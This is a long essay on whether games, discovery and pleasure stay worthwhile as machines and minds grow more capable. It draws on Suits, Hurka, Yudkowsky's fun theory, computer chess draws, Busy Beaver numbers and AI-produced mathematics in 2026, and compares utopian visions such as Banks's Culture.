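In Suits's utopia, machines provide everything. People tire of lying on beaches and turn to games, including some that used to be jobs. A man might build a house by hand because it takes more skill than ordering one. But Suits also imagined that this world might end, with people coming to think that lives made up of games are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and finally ban machine-made ones. Carpenters would then have real work again, much as farm labourers would if a government banned tractors.

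### Is a hard game worth winning?

Hurka thinks difficulty gives games real value, though he doesn't accept that they are the highest good. He thinks building up a successful business is an achievement, unlike tying a shoelace for most people, largely because it is harder.

He illustrates this with a small model of a plan that has one main goal, two goals that serve it, and two more that serve each of those. Each achieved goal is worth 1, plus 1 for every goal below it that served as a means. The four lowest goals are worth 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each, and the main one 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7, so a well-planned chess victory counts for more than a morning of small errands.

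In this model, a player who achieves everything except the final win gets 10. The two players together get 27 from a game with a winner, but only 20 from a draw in which both were trying to win. That may be why draws frustrate people, though a club player who draws with a grandmaster is delighted.

Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, so is loving a hard activity because it is hard. Losers can share this second value. During the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, the baseball player Pete Rose told an opposing coach that it was the greatest game ever played. He said much the same to his manager after his team lost it.

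Many people would still call a triumph over an invented obstacle hollow, and Hurka partly agrees. He thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because an equally difficult achievement is better if it also does good. People in Suits's utopia could go through the steps of practising medicine, but they would not cure anyone who would otherwise stay ill. Their lives would not be worthless, but they would lack something that a doctor's life has now.

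The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects that difficulty is too common to explain the value of games, since winning a just war is also difficult. Hurka (2022) finds this objection puzzling. A just war can be worth more than a game because of what it achieves, but that doesn't settle whether difficulty has some value of its own.

Hurka and Tasioulas disagree about whether difficulty is enough to make a game worth playing. Tasioulas thinks the main good in games is play. A man might build himself a very hard obstacle course, hate every minute on it and impress nobody. On Hurka's model he deserves a fair amount of credit, but his victory seems rather hollow, which favours Tasioulas. *Games and the Good Life* argues that each view contains an insight but neither describes play correctly.

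Yudkowsky takes a position between Suits and those who find games hollow. In *High Challenge*, he points out that a computer game is a kind of artificial work, and that people who write software to play it for them end up staring at a screen that says "YOU WIN". He accepts that sometimes only the result matters. Someone who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should happily buy one from aliens for thirty dollars. But goals like that run out, so people also need activities that are good to pursue.

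For those activities, he wants the effort, the victory and the experience to be real. A runner needs real opponents, a real chance of losing and her own skill and willpower. The race doesn't have to be necessary, but it would be hollow if someone had secretly arranged for her to win, even if she never found out. Whether the contest is real in these ways seems a better test than whether anybody needed it. But by that test, a contest loses much of its point if the result is certain beforehand.

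### When everyone knows the result

Alexander fears that greater knowledge would make many results certain. In his *Book Review*, he observes that success in weightlifting depends mostly on biology and training, and that the sport is exciting because people don't fully understand either. A stranger might have a hidden talent or discover a better way to train. This would change if a genetic test measured everyone's potential exactly, scientists found the best training programme for each person, and a computer predicted what anyone would lift after a year. Only a few people with exceptional genes would compete, to see who could follow the programme most perfectly, and one of them could lose the gold medal because he missed a session for his mother's funeral.

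Robot bodies could make things worse, because the richest competitor would buy the best one. Alexander expects sporting talent to become mainly a talent for arguing about which advantages are fair.

His argument weakens the case for the contest more than the case for the activity. Thousands of people run marathons knowing they will not win and roughly when they will finish, and it is still hard work. But organisers would find it difficult to design a contest around predictions that are never wrong. They could give the weaker lifters a head start, as golf does with handicaps, but a perfect handicap would make every competition end in a tie. Alexander wonders whether people might go to a place where nobody understands genetics and everyone gets a random body.

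He admits that team sports would be harder to predict. A computer might give the Boston Red Sox a 78.6 per cent chance of winning because it couldn't foresee every gust of wind. Chance of this sort keeps the result uncertain, but it doesn't give equal players much to do. Nobody trains for a coin toss, though no contest is more uncertain. If two people play a dice game perfectly, the winner depends only on the rolls.

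Games with hidden information have a similar weakness. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses each throw at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average against anyone. Poker is far more complicated, but in 2015 Michael Bowling and three colleagues announced a nearly perfect strategy for one two-player version. A lifetime of play would not be enough to show reliably that anyone could beat it. Two players using the strategy would still bluff each other, but they would come out about even in the long run.

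Adaptable opponents make better rivals, as long as they have habits. Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who chooses at random gains nothing against him on average. A player who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, but she will lose every round if he notices and switches to scissors. Each therefore has a reason to study the other, which neither would have if both played at random.

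A reader of *High Challenge* suggests that if advanced minds kept redesigning their own brains, they might all arrive at the same design, and a contest between identical players would not be interesting. Real players are a long way from being identical because they cannot work out perfect play in most games.

### Fewer mistakes, more draws

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, her expected score is

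1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, D is 0 and the expected score is one half. If she is 400 points ahead, it is 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 100 points gives 0.64.

As in the contest model, equal gains by both rivals cancel out. Princeton CITP reports that the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, so each doubling of computing power added only a few points.

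Games between equals can change greatly without changing the result of the formula. Two equals each score one half whether they take turns winning or draw every game. Better players draw more often because they make fewer mistakes. In the first official world championship match, in 1886, 15 of the 20 games had a winner. The Spectator Australia reports that less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches had one. Javokhir Sindarov and Gukesh Dommaraju drew the first two games of their title match, which began in November 2026, the second in only 20 moves, according to Chess Mail.

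In 2018, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the best chess engines. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Two more equal programs would probably have drawn even more.

In correspondence chess, human players take days over a move and may use engines. By late 2025, about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments were ending in draws, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025).

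| Games | Use of engines | Share with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| World title match, 1886 | none | 75% |
| Carlsen's five title matches | preparation only | under 25% |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2018 | engines play each other | 16% |
| Many correspondence tournaments by 2025 | during the game | about 2% |

If 98 per cent of games between two players were draws and the better player won the rest, her average score would be 0.51, which is what the Elo formula predicts for someone just 7 points ahead. She would win about one game in fifty, and correspondence games can last for years.

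A post in the forum discussion *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd world correspondence chess championship. The count may have been incomplete, since another discussion, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, includes analysis of a losing move. Ten people eventually shared the title. A few decisive games must have separated them from the other finalists, because everyone would have tied if every game had been drawn.

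### What still decides a game?

The American Jon Edwards won the previous championship with at most two wins, judging by *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. His account in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) suggests that human skill still mattered a little. He says he chose one opening in the final partly because his opponent had played it inaccurately before. He also wanted a fixed pawn structure that would let him manoeuvre his pieces at length.

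Money and hardware also matter. Edwards says in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that Russian players did badly in a team event mainly because sanctions kept them from getting powerful computers. This is close to Alexander's fear about robot bodies.

Constant draws between equal players can also preserve rankings from a time when the players were not equal. One player in the discussion of the 33rd championship calls correspondence chess "a dead sport" because the people at the top are those who were active when engines took over. Nobody can beat them, and they lose only a few points when they draw with someone ranked lower, so they stay at the top.

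Organisers have tried several ways of making draws rarer or less important. The Top Chess Engine Championship, for example, starts games from risky, unbalanced positions. The engines can play each position twice, swapping sides, so that neither gets an unfair advantage. Each engine wins once if the position is too unbalanced, and both games are drawn if it is too balanced. The organisers therefore need positions near the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly better engine might win with one side and hold a draw with the other.

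The Norway Chess tournament gives three points for a win and one for a draw, according to The Week in Chess. After a draw, the players compete for an extra half point in an "Armageddon" game, in which White gets more time but a draw counts as a win for Black, so someone always wins. But if perfect play leads to a draw, Black would win every Armageddon game between players who never made mistakes, and the result would depend only on who was given Black.

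In November 2025, Nickel and the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar began testing another scoring system with 13 correspondence players. A win earns 5 points. In a draw, each player gets 2 points if they finish with equal material; otherwise, the player with more material gets 3 and the other gets 1. A reader objected that players would stop sacrificing pieces for an attack, since they would get fewer points if the game ended in a draw. The system might therefore make scores more varied but games duller.

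Shuffling the pieces at the start makes it harder to rely on memorised openings, but it may not be enough to keep the game worth playing. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports that seven correspondence players took nearly four years to finish such a tournament. They still needed an extra tie-break, which favoured the lower-rated player.

### What solving a game proves

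In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that they had solved checkers (draughts), which they had been working on since 1989. They proved that each player can guarantee at least a draw from the usual starting position. They worked backwards from every position with ten or fewer pieces and forwards from the start until the two searches met, so they didn't need to examine all 500 billion billion possible positions.

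Chess has about a trillion trillion times as many positions. *The future of chess* notes that nobody has proved whether perfect play would end in a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. Go, on its usual 19-by-19 board, has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could list them all.

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any method for playing chess perfectly from every position, on boards of every size, takes time that grows exponentially with the board in the worst cases. J. M. Robson soon proved similar results for checkers and for Go under one common set of rules. Even a far greater intelligence therefore couldn't find a fast general method for these games.

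The results for larger boards don't rule out solving a game on a particular board. Checkers is also hard on larger boards, yet Schaeffer's team solved it on the ordinary one. A shortcut for ordinary chess may exist, even though no fast method works on boards of every size.

A game can be dull even if it is unsolved. Chess is unsolved, yet correspondence players draw nearly all their games, because avoiding defeat is much easier than knowing the best move in every position. Go usually avoids draws by giving White a bonus that includes half a point, but between two perfect players the same colour would then win every time. If advanced minds found a game too easy, they could make the board bigger, but they would also have to check that the new game gave the better player a chance to win.

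A solved game can still be worth playing for people who cannot remember the solution. In June 2025, eighteen years after Schaeffer announced that checkers had been solved, Melikaya Nonyukela challenged Sergio Scarpetta for a world checkers title, and their first game was a draw.

### Playing on after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and chess has since become more popular. The website Chess.com registered its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, though many members rarely play and some have several accounts. The machines' victories clearly didn't stop people from playing, but the growth doesn't show that they made people keener, because online play, the pandemic and a successful television drama about a chess prodigy all contributed to it.

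Someone who plays to be the best at Go loses more when a machine becomes unbeatable than someone who plays to beat a friend. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an opponent that nobody could defeat. He had also quarrelled with the Korean Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. Kasparov, by contrast, kept playing professionally for eight years after losing to Deep Blue.

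In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three colleagues studied over 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to judge each move and looked for moves that departed from all earlier recorded games. After AI surpassed humans, the professionals made better decisions and tried new moves more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before. Some were probably copied from programs. Even so, the programs gave human opponents more to discover and try on each other.

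Face-to-face chess and correspondence chess have the same pieces and moves, but only face-to-face chess bans engines. Many face-to-face games still end with a winner. In Suits's terms, the ban is a rule against an efficient means, like the rule that stops a runner from cutting across the infield. Such rules can keep a game difficult even when the players own something that would make it easy.

Human chess players can agree to play without engines, but a superintelligence couldn't set aside its own ability in the same way. Two of them could instead agree to use only a tiny amount of computing power on each move, so that they made mistakes again, and lower the limit whenever they improved. Each would need a way to check that the other was obeying the limit, and each would have to be willing to lose a game it could have saved by thinking slightly longer.

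## Would growing minds run out of things worth doing?

Two superintelligences could keep chess difficult by changing the game to limit the computing power each may use. A mind could also change itself to enjoy a task, as Peer does in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer is a software copy of a human being, with as much time as he wants. He has studied the brain for sixty-seven years, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Now he carves table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. A program called his exoself has altered him to love the work, so he can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

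Yudkowsky, who admires the book, found this passage horrifying and wrote *Complex Novelty* as part of his reply. He took it to mean that Peer had nothing better left to do. One of his readers thinks the exoself simply picks new occupations at random, and woodwork happened to follow several harder ones. That seems closer to what Egan wrote, but Yudkowsky's question is still worth asking. Williams had argued that a person whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of reasons to live, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what would happen to a mind that kept growing.

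### How learning uses up fun

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Solving a new kind of problem is fun because it teaches something.
2. Whoever has learned the lesson finds similar problems easier and learns less from them.
3. A cleverer mind notices sooner that two problems are alike, so it tires of them sooner.
4. But it can also tackle problems that used to be too hard for it.
5. A growing mind gains more good problems in this way than it loses.
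6. So a mind that keeps growing need not run out.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces while leaving the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second scrambled cube may still be fun, but it teaches much less, and even a four-dimensional version might add nothing as basic. As a boy, Yudkowsky struggled with his cube for months before he looked up the method in a book. He then found that someone had taken the cube apart and put it back together in an arrangement that no moves could solve.

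Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person, but Yudkowsky would bet that no one could teach one to solve a Rubik's Cube. People have outgrown the chimpanzee's puzzles but gained chess, opera and group theory, which seems like a good exchange.

Most of this is ordinary observation about learning, but the claim that a growing mind gains more problems than it loses is conjecture, and most of the argument depends on it. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky suggested that fun space grows exponentially as intelligence rises steadily, but he admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. His evidence is a single comparison, between apes and humans, and nobody knows whether the next step up would bring a similar gain. Yudkowsky thinks Egan believes the opposite, that humans can already understand anything that anyone could. If Egan is right, a larger mind would get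 through the same problems faster and find no new ones.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to make the idea more precise. They define a piece of information as fun for a mind if the mind can understand it and either has never understood it before or enjoys working it out. The second possibility lets a mind get new fun from a truth it already knows. Leonhard Euler, for example, knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but he could still enjoy finding a different proof. Ziesche and Yampolskiy could not prove that any mind has an infinite supply of fun, because all but a finite number of the infinitely many things to learn might be dull.

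### Would the square be enough?

A mind that can hold a description N bits long can represent 2ᴺ different problems. With 20 bits that is about a million, and with 40 bits about a trillion. Most of these problems would be trivial, hopeless or much like one another, so the number of interesting ones must grow more slowly than the total. Yudkowsky argues that even if fun space, the range of things a mind could enjoy, grew only with the square of N, so that doubling N quadrupled it, there would still be far more than a mind could bear to use up before growing again.

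Whether he is right depends on how much faster a larger mind works through its problems, which he doesn't specify. Suppose a mind of size 1 has enough good problems to last 1,000 years, and fun space grows with the square of a mind's size.

| Size of mind | Fun space | Lasts, if speed grows with size | Lasts, if speed grows with the square | Lasts, if speed grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
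| 1 | 1 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 4 | 2,000 years | 1,000 years | 500 years |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |

If a mind's speed rises only in proportion to its size, it can go longer before each new round of growth. If speed rises with the cube of its size, a mind a hundred times as large is bored within ten years. It could escape boredom by growing again, but each stage would be shorter than the last, and it would eventually run out of matter to build itself from.

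Yudkowsky thought a growing mind would have to leave each level of intelligence before it had explored more than a tiny part of what that level offered. He found this sad, as someone who tries to kill every monster in a computer game, and suggested that it might be as much tragedy as an improved life needed.

### Insights that no rule replaces

A mind might also run out of things worth doing if the number of deep ideas were finite and everything left to learn were routine, like the fact that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky used the Busy Beaver numbers to suggest that the supply of deep ideas has no end.

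Busy Beaver numbers come from a very simple kind of computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. A machine with N states has two rules for each state, one for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move, and whether to switch to another state or stop. If the tape starts full of 0s, some of these machines eventually stop and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the largest number of steps that any machine with N states takes before it stops.

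When Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, mathematicians had proved the first four values, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and believed that the fifth was 47,176,870. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group with many amateur members, proved this and checked the proof with a computer program. Nobody is close to finding the sixth. In 2008 mathematicians knew that it had at least 2,880 digits, and in 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

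No general rule can produce all of these numbers. If one could, anybody could use it to find out whether a machine with N states ever stops. They would calculate BB(N) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still going, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this question for every machine. So any method a mathematician uses fails for some value of N, and to go further she needs a different one.

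Machines with six states already lead to difficult mathematics. One of them, in effect, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody knew how to prove that when the Busy Beaver Challenge found it in 2024.

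This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that larger machines keep behaving in new ways. It doesn't establish that each new behavior has a deep idea behind it, and he called the argument suggestive rather than conclusive. He also accepted that someone might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger machines.

### Problems that matter

Several of his readers certainly wouldn't find solving more mathematical problems worthwhile. One reader doesn't see how solving yet another irrelevant problem is better than making another table leg, and a second asks what use anybody would have for the Busy Beaver number BB(254).

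Some of the machines correspond to questions people care about. Mathematicians have built one with 744 states that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. But they built it because they already cared about the hypothesis. Someone working through all the machines with 744 states would encounter a vast number that had nothing to do with any question anyone had ever wondered about. An endless supply of problems may therefore include only a few that matter.

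Yudkowsky's early answer, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, was emotional involvement. Minds would care about new problems as strongly as people care about food, and would feel some satisfaction at each stage of the work as well as at the end. He admitted that what they cared about would be arbitrary, but thought people's love of fatty food was arbitrary too. His answer is closer to Peer's than he might like, since Peer also relies on engineered enthusiasm. Unlike Peer, who learns nothing from making another table leg, Yudkowsky's minds would keep learning.

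Even that difference may matter less to some people than to Yudkowsky. A reader of *Complex Novelty* knows a mathematics professor who still enjoys making bows as a hobby after making a great many. Woodwork seems to be one of the repeatable pleasures that Fischer described, and the professor's enjoyment doesn't depend on how many unsolved problems the universe contains. Yudkowsky has a stronger case against a life that contains only table legs, or one in which a program on a timer chooses what a person loves.

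### The hedonic treadmill

People who never run out of things to do might still come to enjoy them less. The *hedonic treadmill* is people's tendency to get used to good or bad changes and drift back towards their usual level of happiness. Yudkowsky worked out how long someone could offset it by making their greatest pleasure 10 per cent more intense every year.

He assumed that an orgasm releases a millionth of a gram of extra chemicals in the brain's pleasure centres, that these chemicals are as dense as water, and that pleasure increases in proportion to their mass. The limit would come when there was so much of the stuff that it collapsed into a black hole, at about 10⁴⁷ times the original amount. After t years, pleasure would be 1.1ᵗ times as great as at the start, and

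1.1ᵗ = 10⁴⁷ when t = 47 / log₁₀(1.1) ≈ 1,135.

So a 10⁴⁷-fold range of pleasure would last less than 1,200 years.

Yudkowsky said he made up the quantities, but they hardly affect the result. A range a million times larger would last only about 145 years longer. The rate of improvement matters far more. At 1 per cent a year, the same range would last nearly 11,000 years. If each year added the same amount as the first, it would last 10⁴⁸ years, far longer than the age of the universe.

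Pleasure may not depend on the mass of a chemical. Yudkowsky considered a digital mind that recorded its pleasure as a number. A standard 64-bit format can store numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸, enough for the number to grow by 10 per cent a year for nearly 7,500 years, and a mind that reached the limit could switch to a longer format. But nobody knows whether a larger number would make the mind feel better.

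In the small 1978 study that made the treadmill famous, the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 of their neighbours and found that the winners were not significantly happier. People paralysed in accidents were less happy than either group, though not as unhappy as one might expect. Later studies have found that people often adapt only partly. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effect on happiness was smaller. The psychologist Richard Lucas found that people who become severely disabled tend to suffer a lasting fall in satisfaction.

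Even people who adapted completely would not need endless improvement. A woman who gets used to a better house returns to her usual level of happiness and doesn't sink below it. If that level is pleasant, she could stay there for a thousand years without replacing the house. Yudkowsky's calculation applies only to a mind that needs a yearly percentage increase to find life acceptable, and the evidence on adaptation gives little reason to think people do. If genes did hold happiness down whatever anyone achieved, Yudkowsky would remove the mechanism.

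### When an insight needs finding only once

Fun space describes what one mind could enjoy, but many minds may have to share it. A reader of *Complex Novelty* imagines a future in which people copy insights directly from one brain to another. Copying an insight would take no effort, and working it out slowly would feel like a false victory because the answer was already available. The reader concludes that an insight could then be fun only if it was new to everyone.

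Suppose a trillion insights are within reach, and each person wants one new insight a year. Someone who lived alone would have enough for a trillion years. Ten billion people would use them all in a century if they counted only insights that nobody had had before. If everyone grew smarter, more insights might come within reach, but everyone would be competing for the same ones.

The objection is strong against anyone who mainly wants to be first. Being first is a positional good, since only one person or team can be the first to prove a theorem. But Yudkowsky still learned from the Rubik's Cube, even though many people had solved it before him. A child who sees for herself why some arrangements are impossible gains the insight even if others had it before her. Copying insights directly would threaten the pleasure of discovery too, but only for people who chose to copy.

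Mathematicians value both priority and understanding. In 2026 they had a chance to see what happens when a machine reaches the answers first.

### What mathematicians lost in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely from an unreleased model, on 372 families of mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

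About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The proportion with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

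A Lean check also leaves people with work to do, because they have to make sure the statement in the file is the one they care about. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem.

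Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, opened the collection one evening and wept so hard that he woke his daughter. It settled 16 problems he had worked on for years, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University thinks the release wiped out the entire research programmes of some younger mathematicians. He also suggests that people are becoming less willing to talk about their work, as Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports. The reader who worried about copied insights would have predicted much the same, though nobody copied anything between brains.

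Some of the distress has little to do with fun space. A young mathematician who loses a research programme may also lose the chance of a job, and people who suspect that a company has used their ideas have reason to be angry whether or not any good problems remain. Many good problems do remain. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and on roughly nine in ten it produced nothing OpenAI thought worth publishing.

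Mathematicians also still have much to understand in these results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a colleague who discovered that the model had apparently solved one of his favourite problems. He found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that one result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, removed some technical difficulties from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work, though he doesn't know whether anybody understands the proof. An expert who needed a month to understand each family of results would need 31 years to get through a single day's release.

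So the release used up many chances to be the first to solve a problem but far fewer chances to understand one. This may not last, because OpenAI has promised clearer explanations, and good ones could teach a reader in an afternoon what might otherwise have taken years. Many people would welcome that, just as audiences are usually glad to get insights from a good lecture. But those who loved the search would still miss it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the change to spending a lifetime learning to survive in the rainforest and then finding a huge resort with heated pools next door, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

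Humans may not keep choosing what to study either. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. However, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This gives some support to the readers who thought that good problems are scarce even though problems are plentiful, but one mathematician's verdict within days of the release is a rough measure.

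None of this directly tests Yudkowsky's theory that a growing mind would lose its easy problems and gain harder ones. The mathematicians of 2026 lost hard problems to a machine while their own minds stayed much the same. Their experience is a better guide to what might happen to people who live alongside far more capable minds without becoming more capable themselves.

Recent mathematics gives some evidence on whether big discoveries close a subject or open it. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its May disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has already inspired further work, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. A larger case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher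 claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that Sutherland ran the Lean check on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, but requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

If the proof is right, it settles the many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis. It could also open new work. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile says a correct proof could act like a Rosetta Stone between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected, as long as people understand the proof.

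Nobody, including Alpöge, has yet run out of things worth doing. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that his own account of some parts may make no sense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He called the result "a loss of a principal guiding light", but Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, notes that he also expects it to be the dawn of something far greater across science. He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Claude's draft is more than 250,000 pages long, so reading it at a hundred pages a day would take him nearly seven years.

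## How do rival visions of a good future handle rivalry and unequal minds?

Alpöge may choose to spend seven years catching up with a machine, but anyone who describes a good future has to explain how people in general would live beside minds so far ahead of them and share whatever stayed scarce. The company leaders who promise abundance mostly don't explain this. Several novelists and philosophers have tried, and they differ over who allocates scarce things, what people forfeit when they lose a contest, what happens to people who are less capable than everyone else, and whether anyone can leave.

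The best-known of these futures is the Culture, a civilisation in novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. About thirty trillion people live there, mostly on enormous artificial rings called Orbitals, where conscious machines called Minds run transport and factories. Banks's 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* describes human work there as indistinguishable from play or a hobby.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that people are becoming obsolete and could respond in two ways. In a "cyborg utopia" they would merge with machines to keep up with them. In a "virtual utopia" they would leave practical affairs to the machines and devote themselves to games, in roughly Suits's sense. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia.

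Forethought, a research group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. They can do almost anything that harms nobody, they settle their differences by bargaining, and hardly any animal or artificial mind suffers. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, distrusts perfect societies. In *The Inevitable* (2016) he hopes instead for "protopia", in which each year is slightly better than the last. He argues that new technology causes nearly as many problems as it solves, but that the small surplus of benefits adds up.

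In Iceman's online novella *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a superintelligence named CelestAI has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It uploads people into a world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* and creates friends to suit each person. The American philosopher Robert Nozick preferred a framework in which people could found and join whatever communities they liked, which *What is Utopia?* (2016), a post on Danaher's blog, calls a "meta-utopia". In his *Book Review*, Alexander takes up Bostrom's zones without rescue and wonders about an archipelago of places with different amounts of hardship.

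Few of these writers address all four questions, so some entries in this table are inferences.

| Vision | Who allocates what stays scarce | What losers lose | Those who are nobody's equal | Can people leave? | Singleton or several powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture | Voters, custom and barter | Mostly face | Live as the Minds' guests | Yes, without the technology | Several powers |
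| Danaher's cyborgs | Markets, largely | Jobs and income | Fall behind | Only by falling behind | Several powers |
| Danaher's games | Whoever runs the outside world | Little outside the game | Play while machines work | Any one game, yes | Either |
| Common-sense utopia | Bargainers | Nothing essential | Unclear | Yes, for another group | Either |
| Protopia | Markets and governments | Much what they lose now | Unclear | As now | Several powers |
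| Zones without rescue | The residents | Possibly their lives | Keep superior minds out | Disputed | Needs a border guard |
| Nozick's framework | Each community | Membership, at worst | Join whoever will have them | Yes | Needs an enforcer |
| *Friendship Is Optimal* | CelestAI | Nothing CelestAI thinks they value | Get companions made to match | No | Singleton |

### Who gets the concert tickets?

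In Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000), a celebrated composer gives a concert on an Orbital. Anyone can attend a simulation so convincing that its designers have to add cues to remind people it isn't real. But more people want to be in the stadium than it can seat, so they begin trading favours for tickets. They invite people they can't stand to dinner, and even agree to go camping with them. The Orbital's Mind remarks that they have reinvented money. Alan Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis), wonders whether a society without scarcity is possible.

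This is a decent way to allocate seats. Nobody in the Culture is rich, so a person's willingness to go camping with a bore is a reasonable measure of how much they want to hear the music. Unlike the effort in Tullock's contest, the camping trip isn't wasted, because the bore gets company. A lottery would be equally fair, but it would give some tickets to people who didn't much care. In a society with large fortunes, the same trading would fill the stadium with the wealthy.

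The Culture settles shared questions by voting. Anyone can propose a ballot at any time, and everyone affected by the result, human or machine, has one vote. The Minds then usually carry out the decision. Humans serve as liaison officers, often in rotation, because the Culture tries to give people power in inverse proportion to how much they want it. Passengers on a starship have less say, though Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

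Voting doesn't help someone who always loses, but in the Culture a losing minority can leave. When its ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, the minority declared itself neutral and left. It included millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, and many never came back. People who share a river or a planet can't separate so easily.

### Who gets the galaxies?

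In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that common-sense utopia, which sounds like it would satisfy nearly everyone, may fall far short of the best possible future.

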